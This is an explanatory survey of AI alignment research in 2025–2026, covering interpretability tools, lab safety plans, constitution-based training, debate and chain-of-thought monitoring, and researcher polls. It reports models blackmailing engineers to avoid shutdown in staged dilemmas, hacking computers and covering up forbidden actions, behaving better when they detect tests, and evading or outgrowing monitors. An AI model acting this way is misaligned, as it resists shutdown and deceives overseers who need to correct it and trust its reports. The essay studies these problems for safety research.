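Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tried a more practical test of them. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the detector's training data. They compared the results with those of a linear probe, one of the simplest tools. To build a probe, researchers record the network's activity on labelled examples from two groups, then find a weight for each neuron so that the weighted sum separates the groups. In the toy example, weights of 1, 1 and −1 give cats a score of 2, pianos 1, and chairs and bread 0, so any score above 1.5 means "cat".

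The linear probes coped better with unfamiliar prompts than a detector built from a few meaningful features, although the team had expected the opposite. The probes also needed little compute. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders less priority "for the moment".

Kantamneni and Engels (2025), then at MIT, reached a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They pointed out that earlier studies reporting success had each examined a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. Detectors built on autoencoders did not consistently beat strong baselines (the best simple alternatives), even under difficult conditions where they might be expected to help. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their informal summary, adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Newer autoencoders had kept improving on that measure, but if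 it does not track anything researchers care about, the quick feedback it gave the field was partly misleading.

These tests favour the probe in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder can find things nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used one to investigate why Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models, sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments, but when the researchers blocked them, the model became more aggressive. The features had apparently been part of its reasoning about why it should not go ahead. Members of an Anthropic research fellowship still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" in the company's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026).

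### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and would work on whatever seemed most likely to help the arrival of AGI go well. Its members were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, their own and other people's. The autoencoders' reconstruction error showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled part of a network to find out what it did, other parts compensated, which made the result hard to interpret. Most techniques also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools.

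Newer models had meanwhile begun to behave in ways worth studying for safety. The team's main example came from Anthropic, in whose tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved especially well in them. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of contrasting prompts, used the difference in the model's activity between them as a direction for "this is a test", and subtracted that direction while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of effort to make them find cleaner directions.

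DeepMind's team now recommends that researchers choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that would, if solved, give real evidence of progress towards a longer-term goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first and adding complexity only when those fail. Curiosity-driven work should have a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and then be tested on a proxy task. A proxy task can still be about understanding. In one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it.

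The team concedes that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only models thinking "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a badly chosen test and miss strategic deception. The team says it wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it considers AGI within two to five years likely enough to place especially high value on quick results. Someone confident that AGI is far off would feel less urgency, although the team argues that regular feedback would still be useful.

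The Google DeepMind team does not want ambitious reverse engineering to stop, and calls it "one bet among several". More controversially, the team proposes that people should also judge ambitious work by whether it helps with tasks. It says the new approach is not really mechanistic interpretability, and that the label doesn't matter.

### Anthropic turns to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team had led the work on sparse autoencoders. Its long-term aim was to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but this had proved difficult. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

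Events at the company had also increased demand for quicker answers. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. The usual way to find out is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, overseers will need to examine the computations inside the models.

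The most promising tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. It is structured like a sparse autoencoder, but the middle step is a written description instead of a list of features. One copy of the model turns the activity into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate rebuilding, which pushes the first to include useful information in its text.

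Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Automated investigators were also better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they had the method. But its training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

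Such translators have other weaknesses. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the translator is a network that nobody understands, and it tends to produce guesses when it lacks the answer. It may miss kinds of misbehaviour that its training did not cover, and if it is a copy of the model it examines, it might share that model's faults. If developers trained a model until the translator stopped flagging problems, the model's reasoning might just change into a form the translator can't read. Lindsey writes that translating activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

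Another new tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which patterns of activity make a model more likely to say a particular word later. When asked for the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, Claude has to identify France before it can answer "the euro", and the lens detects "France" although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the answer changed to China's currency. Other researchers soon produced an improved version of the lens, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for October describes a third version that builds on both. This is the kind of steady puzzle-solving that Kuhn called normal science, although it concerns one instrument and has gone on for only a few months.

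### The case for ambitious work

Some researchers think the pragmatists gave up on the larger goal because they misunderstood the networks. Nick Cammarata, who in 2019 helped find the example that introduced superposition, now says he and his colleague misread it. They saw a car feature in an image model that seemed to be spread across neurons for dogs, and concluded that the network was storing cars wherever it had room. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he writes that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published example.

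He thinks most individual neurons are readable after all. When he retrained the same image model with ordinary improvements to its design, but no change in size or data, the share of readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from China, counted the two directions of each neuron's activity as separate cases. About 90% of the cases had one main function, another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had put the share of interpretable neurons in a language model at about 1.7%.

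He thinks many neurons that seemed to have unrelated uses had developed new uses from old ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might miss the connection. If he is right, researchers can skip the autoencoder and do "rapid normal science on the network itself", with AI agents running the experiments.

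Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on how one counts weak activity and what one considers a single job. A determined reader may also find a story connecting almost any set of examples. Auditing a network with random settings would show how often that happens, much as scanning a dead salmon showed that brain scans can register activity where there is none.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, offer some support from a different group, Anthropic's fellowship programme. They found that single neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had the same weakness. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

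Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, has also published a rather different case for deeper understanding. *The World Inside Neural Networks* argues that networks often represent concepts as curves and surfaces. For example, language models arrange the months of the year in a loop because January follows December. Goodfire's researchers trained a small network to predict pictures of a car on a hill and found that it represented the car's position along a curve. When they moved the network's activity along the curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the picture became garbled or the car jumped.

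Sparse autoencoders describe such curves badly because they look for separate directions. In a language model, Goodfire found a surface that arranges words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". An autoencoder had split this surface into 23 features, and their labels, such as words beginning with "Hor" and "human evolutionary history", don't reveal the connection to rhyme. Goodfire still considers autoencoders useful for breaking down activity on a large scale.

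John Wentworth, who forecast in 2022 that alignment research would converge, thinks interpretability lacks a theory of what to look for. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he argues that engineering by trial and error works well mainly where a sound theory has already narrowed the options. He studies natural abstraction, the idea that the world itself makes some summaries better than others. In a box of gas, for example, collisions quickly wipe out almost all information about where each molecule started, so only a few quantities, such as total energy, number of molecules and volume, remain useful for prediction. This would be true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, so all of them would have reason to use the same concepts.

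Wentworth and his collaborators have mathematical results about which information a good summary must contain. They do not yet know how a mind would naturally represent that information, or what general rules govern the laws, such as the gas laws, that connect these summaries. They know still less about how structure in the world ends up inside a trained network. Wentworth calls this problem wide open and thinks most current interpretability research has little bearing on it.

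One commenter on his post objected that he was trying to build a general theory from a few examples and was treating very different kinds of concept as one. Another difficulty for his argument is that deep learning succeeded without much theory of why it works. But theory may matter more for predicting what a system will do in a new situation than for building a capable one.

### What kind of agreement is this?

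The changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic are best understood as agreement on a practical standard of success. Both teams now judge a method by whether it helps people find or fix a safety problem in a current model. Machine learning before 2012 also had a shared standard and competing methods, but the agreement in interpretability is looser because teams mostly choose their own tests.

The two teams did not reach this view independently. DeepMind's leading example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Engels, who had helped show the weakness of sparse autoencoders at MIT, co-wrote DeepMind's pragmatic vision, and Kantamneni, his co-author at MIT, went on to help develop Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. Both teams also belong to companies that have to check their own models before release. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence about the best way to do research than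 it would be if they had reached it separately.

The sparse autoencoder has failed as a candidate paradigm for the whole of interpretability. Researchers still use it as one tool among several, and no other candidate has replaced it. They disagree about whether the basic unit of explanation is a neuron, a sparse feature or a curved surface, and people at a single company defend two of these. Researchers can use a natural language autoencoder without settling that question, since it can describe what a model is thinking without explaining how. Two leading teams have mostly set the old goal aside and kept working without a new theory, which suggests that the goal never guided their work as strongly as one of Kuhn's paradigms would.

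The closest thing to a shared model problem may be the work on AI systems that recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then, in a similar way, in Claude Mythos Preview. They found signs that Mythos Preview knew it was in a test 8% to 17% of the time, and suppressing those signs modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. A newcomer could try the same steps on another model. But the researchers could not tell whether they had removed nearly all of Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested or hardly any of it, so they cannot yet tell when the problem is solved.

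## Have researchers gathered around oversight and training?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe similar safety work. All three train models towards stated principles, use AI systems to help judge other AI systems, read what models write while reasoning, and test models before release. Because these companies build many of the models that alignment researchers study, their practices tend to spread.

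The companies publish their plans in different forms. Google DeepMind wrote a long technical plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) updates it. OpenAI has described its thinking in several posts and in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by its chief scientist, Pachocki. Anthropic explains its approach to training most clearly in its research posts and in *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it intends for its model Claude.

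| Element | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training towards stated principles | A constitution that describes Claude's character | Experiments with documents that teach good principles | A Model Spec that ranks whose instructions count |
| AI-assisted oversight | Claude reviews and rewrites training examples | Debate and other methods for work people can't easily check | AI graders compare behaviour with a written standard |
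| Monitoring of reasoning | Reads written reasoning and translates internal activity into text | Studies when models can evade a monitor | Its "primary bet"; tries not to train on the reasoning itself |
| Testing before release | Staged dilemmas and automated audits | Staged dilemmas, automated audits and tests of stealth | Fixed tests, simulated deployment and adversarial audits |
| Plan if written reasoning stops being informative | Better tools for reading internal activity | AI control, which assumes the model may be hostile | Models that are easier to monitor, and monitors that see inside them |

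The companies differ most in the last row, because each would fall back on a different line of research. They also use the same elements at different stages. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) counts monitoring as a form of measurement, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards from the first experiments to public use.

Some of the overlap consists of shared tools. Google DeepMind built Gram, its automated auditing system, on Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri. DeepMind narrowed the audits to sabotage and made the scenarios more realistic. This is a practical convergence of methods, but it also means the two companies' audits could share blind spots.

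### Teaching a model reasons

Pachocki divides the alignment training that companies now use into two classes. One is reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that a grader, usually an AI system, finds consistent with a written standard. The other relies on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from text. Developers can add documents that encourage good behaviour, or try to bring out what the model has learned about AI systems that behave well.

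*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of both. In 2025, Anthropic placed models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers who were about to shut them down. Kutasov and colleagues traced the problem in Claude 4 to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used tools. They think Claude took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction often do. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

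They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three staged dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its ethics | 3% |
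| The same, with almost three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

The advice examples worked as well as the best of the others with about 1/28 as much text, although they resemble the test much less. In each one, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the AI helps them think it through. To make the examples, Claude drafted an answer, then rewrote it after rereading it alongside the relevant part of its constitution. The table's last row shows how much of the effect came from that rewrite.

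The copy that learned from advice also did better on a broader automated audit, whereas training on near-duplicates of the test mostly improved the test score. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such near-duplicates. It then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour also reappeared when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Both findings make its good score weak evidence of how it behaves outside the test.

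In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Pachocki doubts that such gains survive enough pressure. If a model has learned to think in an "aligned" way and training then pushes it to achieve very hard goals, it may learn to bend those thoughts to suit the goals. Anthropic's persistence test doesn't settle this, because its reinforcement learning used only exercises meant to make the model harmless. Anthropic has used the techniques in every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues report no systematic evidence about how the techniques work at larger scales. They don't claim that the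 techniques would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they can't fully explain why the techniques work. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote later in 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly.

### Did OpenAI reach the same method independently?

OpenAI published its first Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, in 2024. The spec centres on a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions. A fixed safety rule overrides a user's request for help with a bomb, but a user who asks the model to make fun of them can normally override a weaker default against abuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of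 what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everybody.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It did so because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company has been exploring new ways to teach these values but has not yet shared results. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

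Anthropic had made a similar change nine months earlier. Its previous constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails, while the January 2026 version relies more on judging each situation, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Reuters story, says OpenAI's update echoes Anthropic's approach.

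The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts of the Spec and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he finds its philosophy much the same as before. The Spec still consists of rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks this contrast has, if anything, widened. OpenAI removed the sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious" as part of what it called retiring style guidance. Less than two months earlier, in September, Pachocki had written that an aligned AI should act with "love for humanity".

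The two readings are compatible because the companies share a method but disagree about what the standard should contain. Both write down a standard, train models towards it and test them against it, and Pachocki treats "spec" and "constitution" as two names for the same kind of thing. Under OpenAI's standard, a model should warn a person who is making a mistake and then let them make it, even if it predicts that they will regret it.

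There is little reason to think the companies arrived at the method separately. Jan Leike, a co-author of *Teaching Claude Why*, helped lead alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues say they hope other companies will apply similar techniques, and Google DeepMind has published work on using synthetic documents to give models good traits. But imitation may not be the whole explanation, because more capable models can apply broad principles that earlier models would have misread. Several companies would therefore have had reason to rely less on detailed rules at around the same time.

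A replication by another developer would be more informative than the order of events. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers' models may respond differently and that details they didn't document may matter. If OpenAI or Google trained one of its own models on the advice examples and saw a similar drop in misbehaviour, the experiment would start to look like one of Kuhn's exemplars, a solved problem that others can extend.

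### Judging work that people cannot check

All this training depends on someone being able to recognise good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues met this problem on a small scale. They got worse results when they selected training examples using the model that normally scores Claude's answers than when they used a simple AI judge, probably because the scoring model poorly captured how an AI should act in such dilemmas.

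Supervising models gets harder as they become more capable than their supervisors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares the problem to judging a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The paper aims for "amplified oversight", meaning feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect.

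An early idea for achieving this was amplification, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes as Amp(M). A person answers a question with help from a model M, and M then learns to imitate their joint answers. The person repeats the process with the improved model and can then answer harder questions.

Debate, the method on which Google DeepMind's oversight team now spends most of its effort, uses competition instead. Suppose the question is whether a long computer program is safe to run:

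1. One AI system argues that the program is safe and splits its case into smaller claims, perhaps one for each part of the program.
2. A second system picks the claim it thinks is false.
3. The first system splits that claim in turn, and they continue until the dispute is about something a person can check.
4. The person checks only that last point, and whoever is right about it wins.

The hope in debate is that a capable opponent will find the false step that any false conclusion must rest on. But a dishonest debater can make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, splitting an easy question into many hard ones so that nobody can tell where the mistake is. If one step in a hundred is false and the opponent has to guess which, it will be right 1% of the time.

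Google DeepMind's researchers have published a variant, prover-estimator debate, that reduces this problem. The opponent, or estimator, no longer has to pick a step. It gives each one a probability of being true, and the first debater, or prover, must say which probability is unreasonable. In the example, the estimator can give all hundred steps a probability of 99%. If it treats them as independent, the chance that every step holds is

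0.99^100 ≈ 37%

which is too low to support the conclusion. The dishonest prover can't name a step that deserves a different number, because it has made the steps too hard to judge.

The same arithmetic can hurt an honest prover. If all hundred steps are true but the estimator rates each at 99%, the prover has to show that 99% is too low, which may be hard because the gap is so small. The method therefore suits arguments that remain convincing when each step is slightly in doubt.

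The result is theoretical, and by July 2026 the team had not yet published its experiments on debate. Shah and Farquhar do report that human judges checking facts in AI answers did much better when an AI system gave them evidence. But also showing them the system's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, which lowered their accuracy. A debate that overwhelms its judge could fail in the same way.

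Another of the team's methods, MONA, removes an incentive to cheat instead of strengthening the judge. Training rewards each step based only on whether an overseer thinks it is a good move, ignoring the eventual outcome. The model therefore gains nothing from a trick that takes several steps to work, even one the overseer would not have noticed. It can still learn long plans, provided the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

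Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected but had received less effort than he had hoped. The limited effort is consistent with the topic's share of conference papers on safety, which is about 6%. All three companies use AI to judge AI, but mostly for routine grading, and few researchers work on the harder version of scalable oversight.

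### A joint statement on written reasoning

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on models' written reasoning. Rival companies rarely endorse a shared technical position. The paper argues that overseers can look for bad intentions in this reasoning, and that developers should try to preserve this opportunity, described in the subtitle as "new and fragile".

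Shah and Farquhar, whose team co-wrote the paper, say the prevailing opinion had been that written reasoning is useless for oversight because it is often unfaithful to how a model reaches its answer. They reply that unfaithful reasoning mostly appears on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write anything down. On a hard task it does, so the text has to contain information about what the model is doing. In a follow-up experiment, Google DeepMind found that models struggled to evade a monitor when they needed written reasoning to complete the task. The argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, but models usually reason in ordinary language because they learned from it in pretraining.

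Developers can easily make a model's written reasoning unreliable. If they punish a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. OpenAI therefore tries to reward only the results of reasoning. It also hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from users, partly to avoid pressure to make the text look better.

Shah and Farquhar think their work helped produce a "tentative industry consensus" that written reasoning is worth preserving. They are judging their own influence, but this is still a better example of convergence than the similar rows in the table. Researchers at competing companies accepted an argument that contradicted a common view, and others can test its prediction.

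The consensus may not be useful for long. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measurements imperfect but expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

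### Do the consensus documents set priorities?

Broader groups have also published statements of agreement. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which an international group of researchers drew up in 2025, sorts problems into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. Despite its title, it mostly describes the field rather than ranking the problems, so an interpretability researcher and a researcher working on formal proofs could both sign it even if neither thought the other's work was worth funding.

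The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 30 states have endorsed, reviews evidence and doesn't choose a research programme, and the same is true of its 2026 edition. Adam Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, wrote at the end of 2025 that the report found considerable progress by developers but no method that reliably prevents unsafe outputs, even flagrant ones (Gleave, *AI in 2025* (2025)). This is agreement that a problem is unsolved, whereas a paradigm in Kuhn's sense also includes an accepted way of solving it.

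### Iteration or dead end?

Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks researchers can solve the problem step by step, and told Transformer that they can improve safeguards "incrementally with our models". Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, rather than having to align a very powerful system at the first attempt, as many people once feared. He argues this is possible because progress has been smooth and no single new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage.

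Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. Its team used to avoid working on the alignment of current Gemini models because it considered them a poor guide to future risks. It now thinks they are probably similar enough to the systems that will soon speed up AI research for alignment progress to carry over. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah, who leads the team, says it often plans between three months and five years ahead and isn't waiting for a method that would align any superintelligence.

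Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to start breaking down once models are far more capable than people. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Shah accepted that there is some risk when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over, but argued that researchers can practise the underlying tasks in advance, such as overseeing a more capable system.

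Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, reject the whole approach. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, part of the online companion to their book, they call current methods a dead end for alignment, even if they work well for making AI more capable. They think people could align a superintelligence in principle, with much better understanding and different formal tools. They point out that nobody knows exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and that existing models already show enough unexplained behaviour to occupy researchers for decades.

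The two sides can draw different lessons from the same events. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company took this as support for releasing models gradually. A pessimist would point out that the tests had missed the failures, and that developers might not get a second attempt with a more capable model.

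Some people inside the companies share their critics' doubts. Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how training generalises and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. He also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with both points, but they reject the idea that repeated testing can make up for the missing theory. The shared practice falls short of a paradigm on this point, because Kuhn's normal scientists assume that their puzzles can be solved within the existing approach, and even some of the people who use this approach aren't sure that theirs can.

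The early 2026 retrospective *Have we already lost?* suggests that many of them nevertheless followed a common plan. As its author understood the plan in 2024, the AI safety community would buy time through voluntary commitments by companies, make AI systems safe enough to use for research, and then have those systems help solve the remaining problems. The safety methods only had to work on systems that could double or triple researchers' productivity. The last step received the least thought, and many people hoped to "wing it".

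One reader replied that this was "the Constellation Plan", after an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, not the whole field's plan, and that others had been working to preserve alternatives. But the idea has spread well beyond Constellation. Pachocki lists building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment among OpenAI's main aims, and Google DeepMind wants to align near-future Gemini models partly in case they end up driving AI research.

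## What do alignment researchers say when asked?

Researchers who study the same subject or follow the same company plan can still disagree about whether the work will succeed. Four surveys of researchers' views from 2024 to 2026 found plenty of disagreement, but the questions and respondents differed between surveys, so the results can't show whether the disagreement is shrinking.

Consensus statements are a poor substitute for asking researchers directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was revised over several rounds of comments to bring out points of broad consensus, so readers can't tell what the participants disagreed about, or how strongly.

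### The CaML polls, summer 2026

CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning) tries to build compassion for all sentient beings into AI systems. It asked 14 named people to rate 14 statements privately on a scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). It then put the same statements, plus one more, to an open vote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. The open vote drew 1,444 votes, about 96 per statement.

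In the community, 84% agreed with the statement that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel's average was only +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Even if the 14 panellists were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points either way, so the average is not evidence that the panel leans in either direction. One panellist expected trouble only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave a model a lot of influence over training, for example that of its successors.

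The community disagreed most about whether AI safety researchers neglect non-human suffering. The standard deviation of the answers was 3.1, close to the roughly 3.2 expected if people had picked points on the scale at random. Some of this disagreement came from different readings of "neglected". People who agreed tended to compare the attention that animals and digital minds receive with how much they might suffer, while people who disagreed tended to compare it with how little most of the public cares.

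Neither the panel nor the community voters represent alignment researchers well. The commenter Howie Lempel pointed out that about half the panel seemed to work mainly on animals, digital minds or the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which isn't true of alignment researchers in general. CaML agreed. The panel's make-up may explain why it leaned towards thinking that extra work on astronomical suffering is more valuable than extra work on existential risk (+1.2), while the community leaned against this view (−1.2). The community vote was also biased, because people could vote on only one forum, although CaML advertised it elsewhere too.

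A poll can record agreement that doesn't exist, because someone who thinks today's methods nearly suffice could give the same answer as someone who thinks they are hopeless. In an earlier round in June, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*) asked whether robust alignment requires some intervention during pretraining. Michael Dickens, who later joined the panel, called this the wrong question because he expects no current approach to work. Brazilek replied that "disagree" covered both the view that later training is enough and the view that the field needs a new paradigm.

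Another respondent, Dawn Drescher, said people don't even mean the same thing by "alignment". In her experience, those interested in agent foundations mean something very demanding, while others mean roughly that the AI tries to act as a well-intentioned person would.

### AI safety leaders, February 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk. Before the 2026 meeting, 59 attendees answered a survey and agreed to make their answers public. They estimated the probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median was 25%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

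Some of this spread also came from the wording. One attendee put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

Attendees agreed more about timing. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. Attendees gave a median answer of 2033 for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, and the middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036.

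Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. When attendees chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14. The others may have thought it important but already well resourced. In memos written for the meeting, attendees disagreed about how well alignment is going and whether using AI to do alignment research is a strategy or just a hope.

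A critic objected that the organisers had partly selected attendees for shared views, given them memos by some of the best-known people in the same circle, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field think. He guessed the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. One of the people behind the survey replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Another critic listed groups he thought the meeting might under-represent, including academic machine learning researchers and supporters of a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about half of those groups were decently represented.

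Selection could explain much of the agreement on timing. People who think AGI is a century away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety, and few of them would have been at the summit. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers more broadly, the middle half of answers about when machines could fully automate human work ran from about 2045 to after 2120. Full automation is a higher bar than automating 90% of jobs, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

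### Experts rate 105 research areas

The most detailed survey of research priorities covers technical work on AI reliability and security, a broader field than alignment. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written important papers in these areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied anonymously, about half from universities.

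Each expert chose the categories they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements. An area counted as important if solving its core problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It counted as tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by

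promise = average importance × average tractability

They left out 29 areas with too few ratings, including all those on privacy and fairness, and ranked the other 76. Evaluation and monitoring ranked highest. The table gives importance ratings for some of the areas. Variance measures how far ratings spread around their average. It is 0 if everyone gives the same rating and slightly more than 4 if half choose 1 and half choose 5.

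| Research area | Rank | Average importance | Variance | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 3 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 6 | 4.38 | 0.38 | 16 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 0.55 | 8 |
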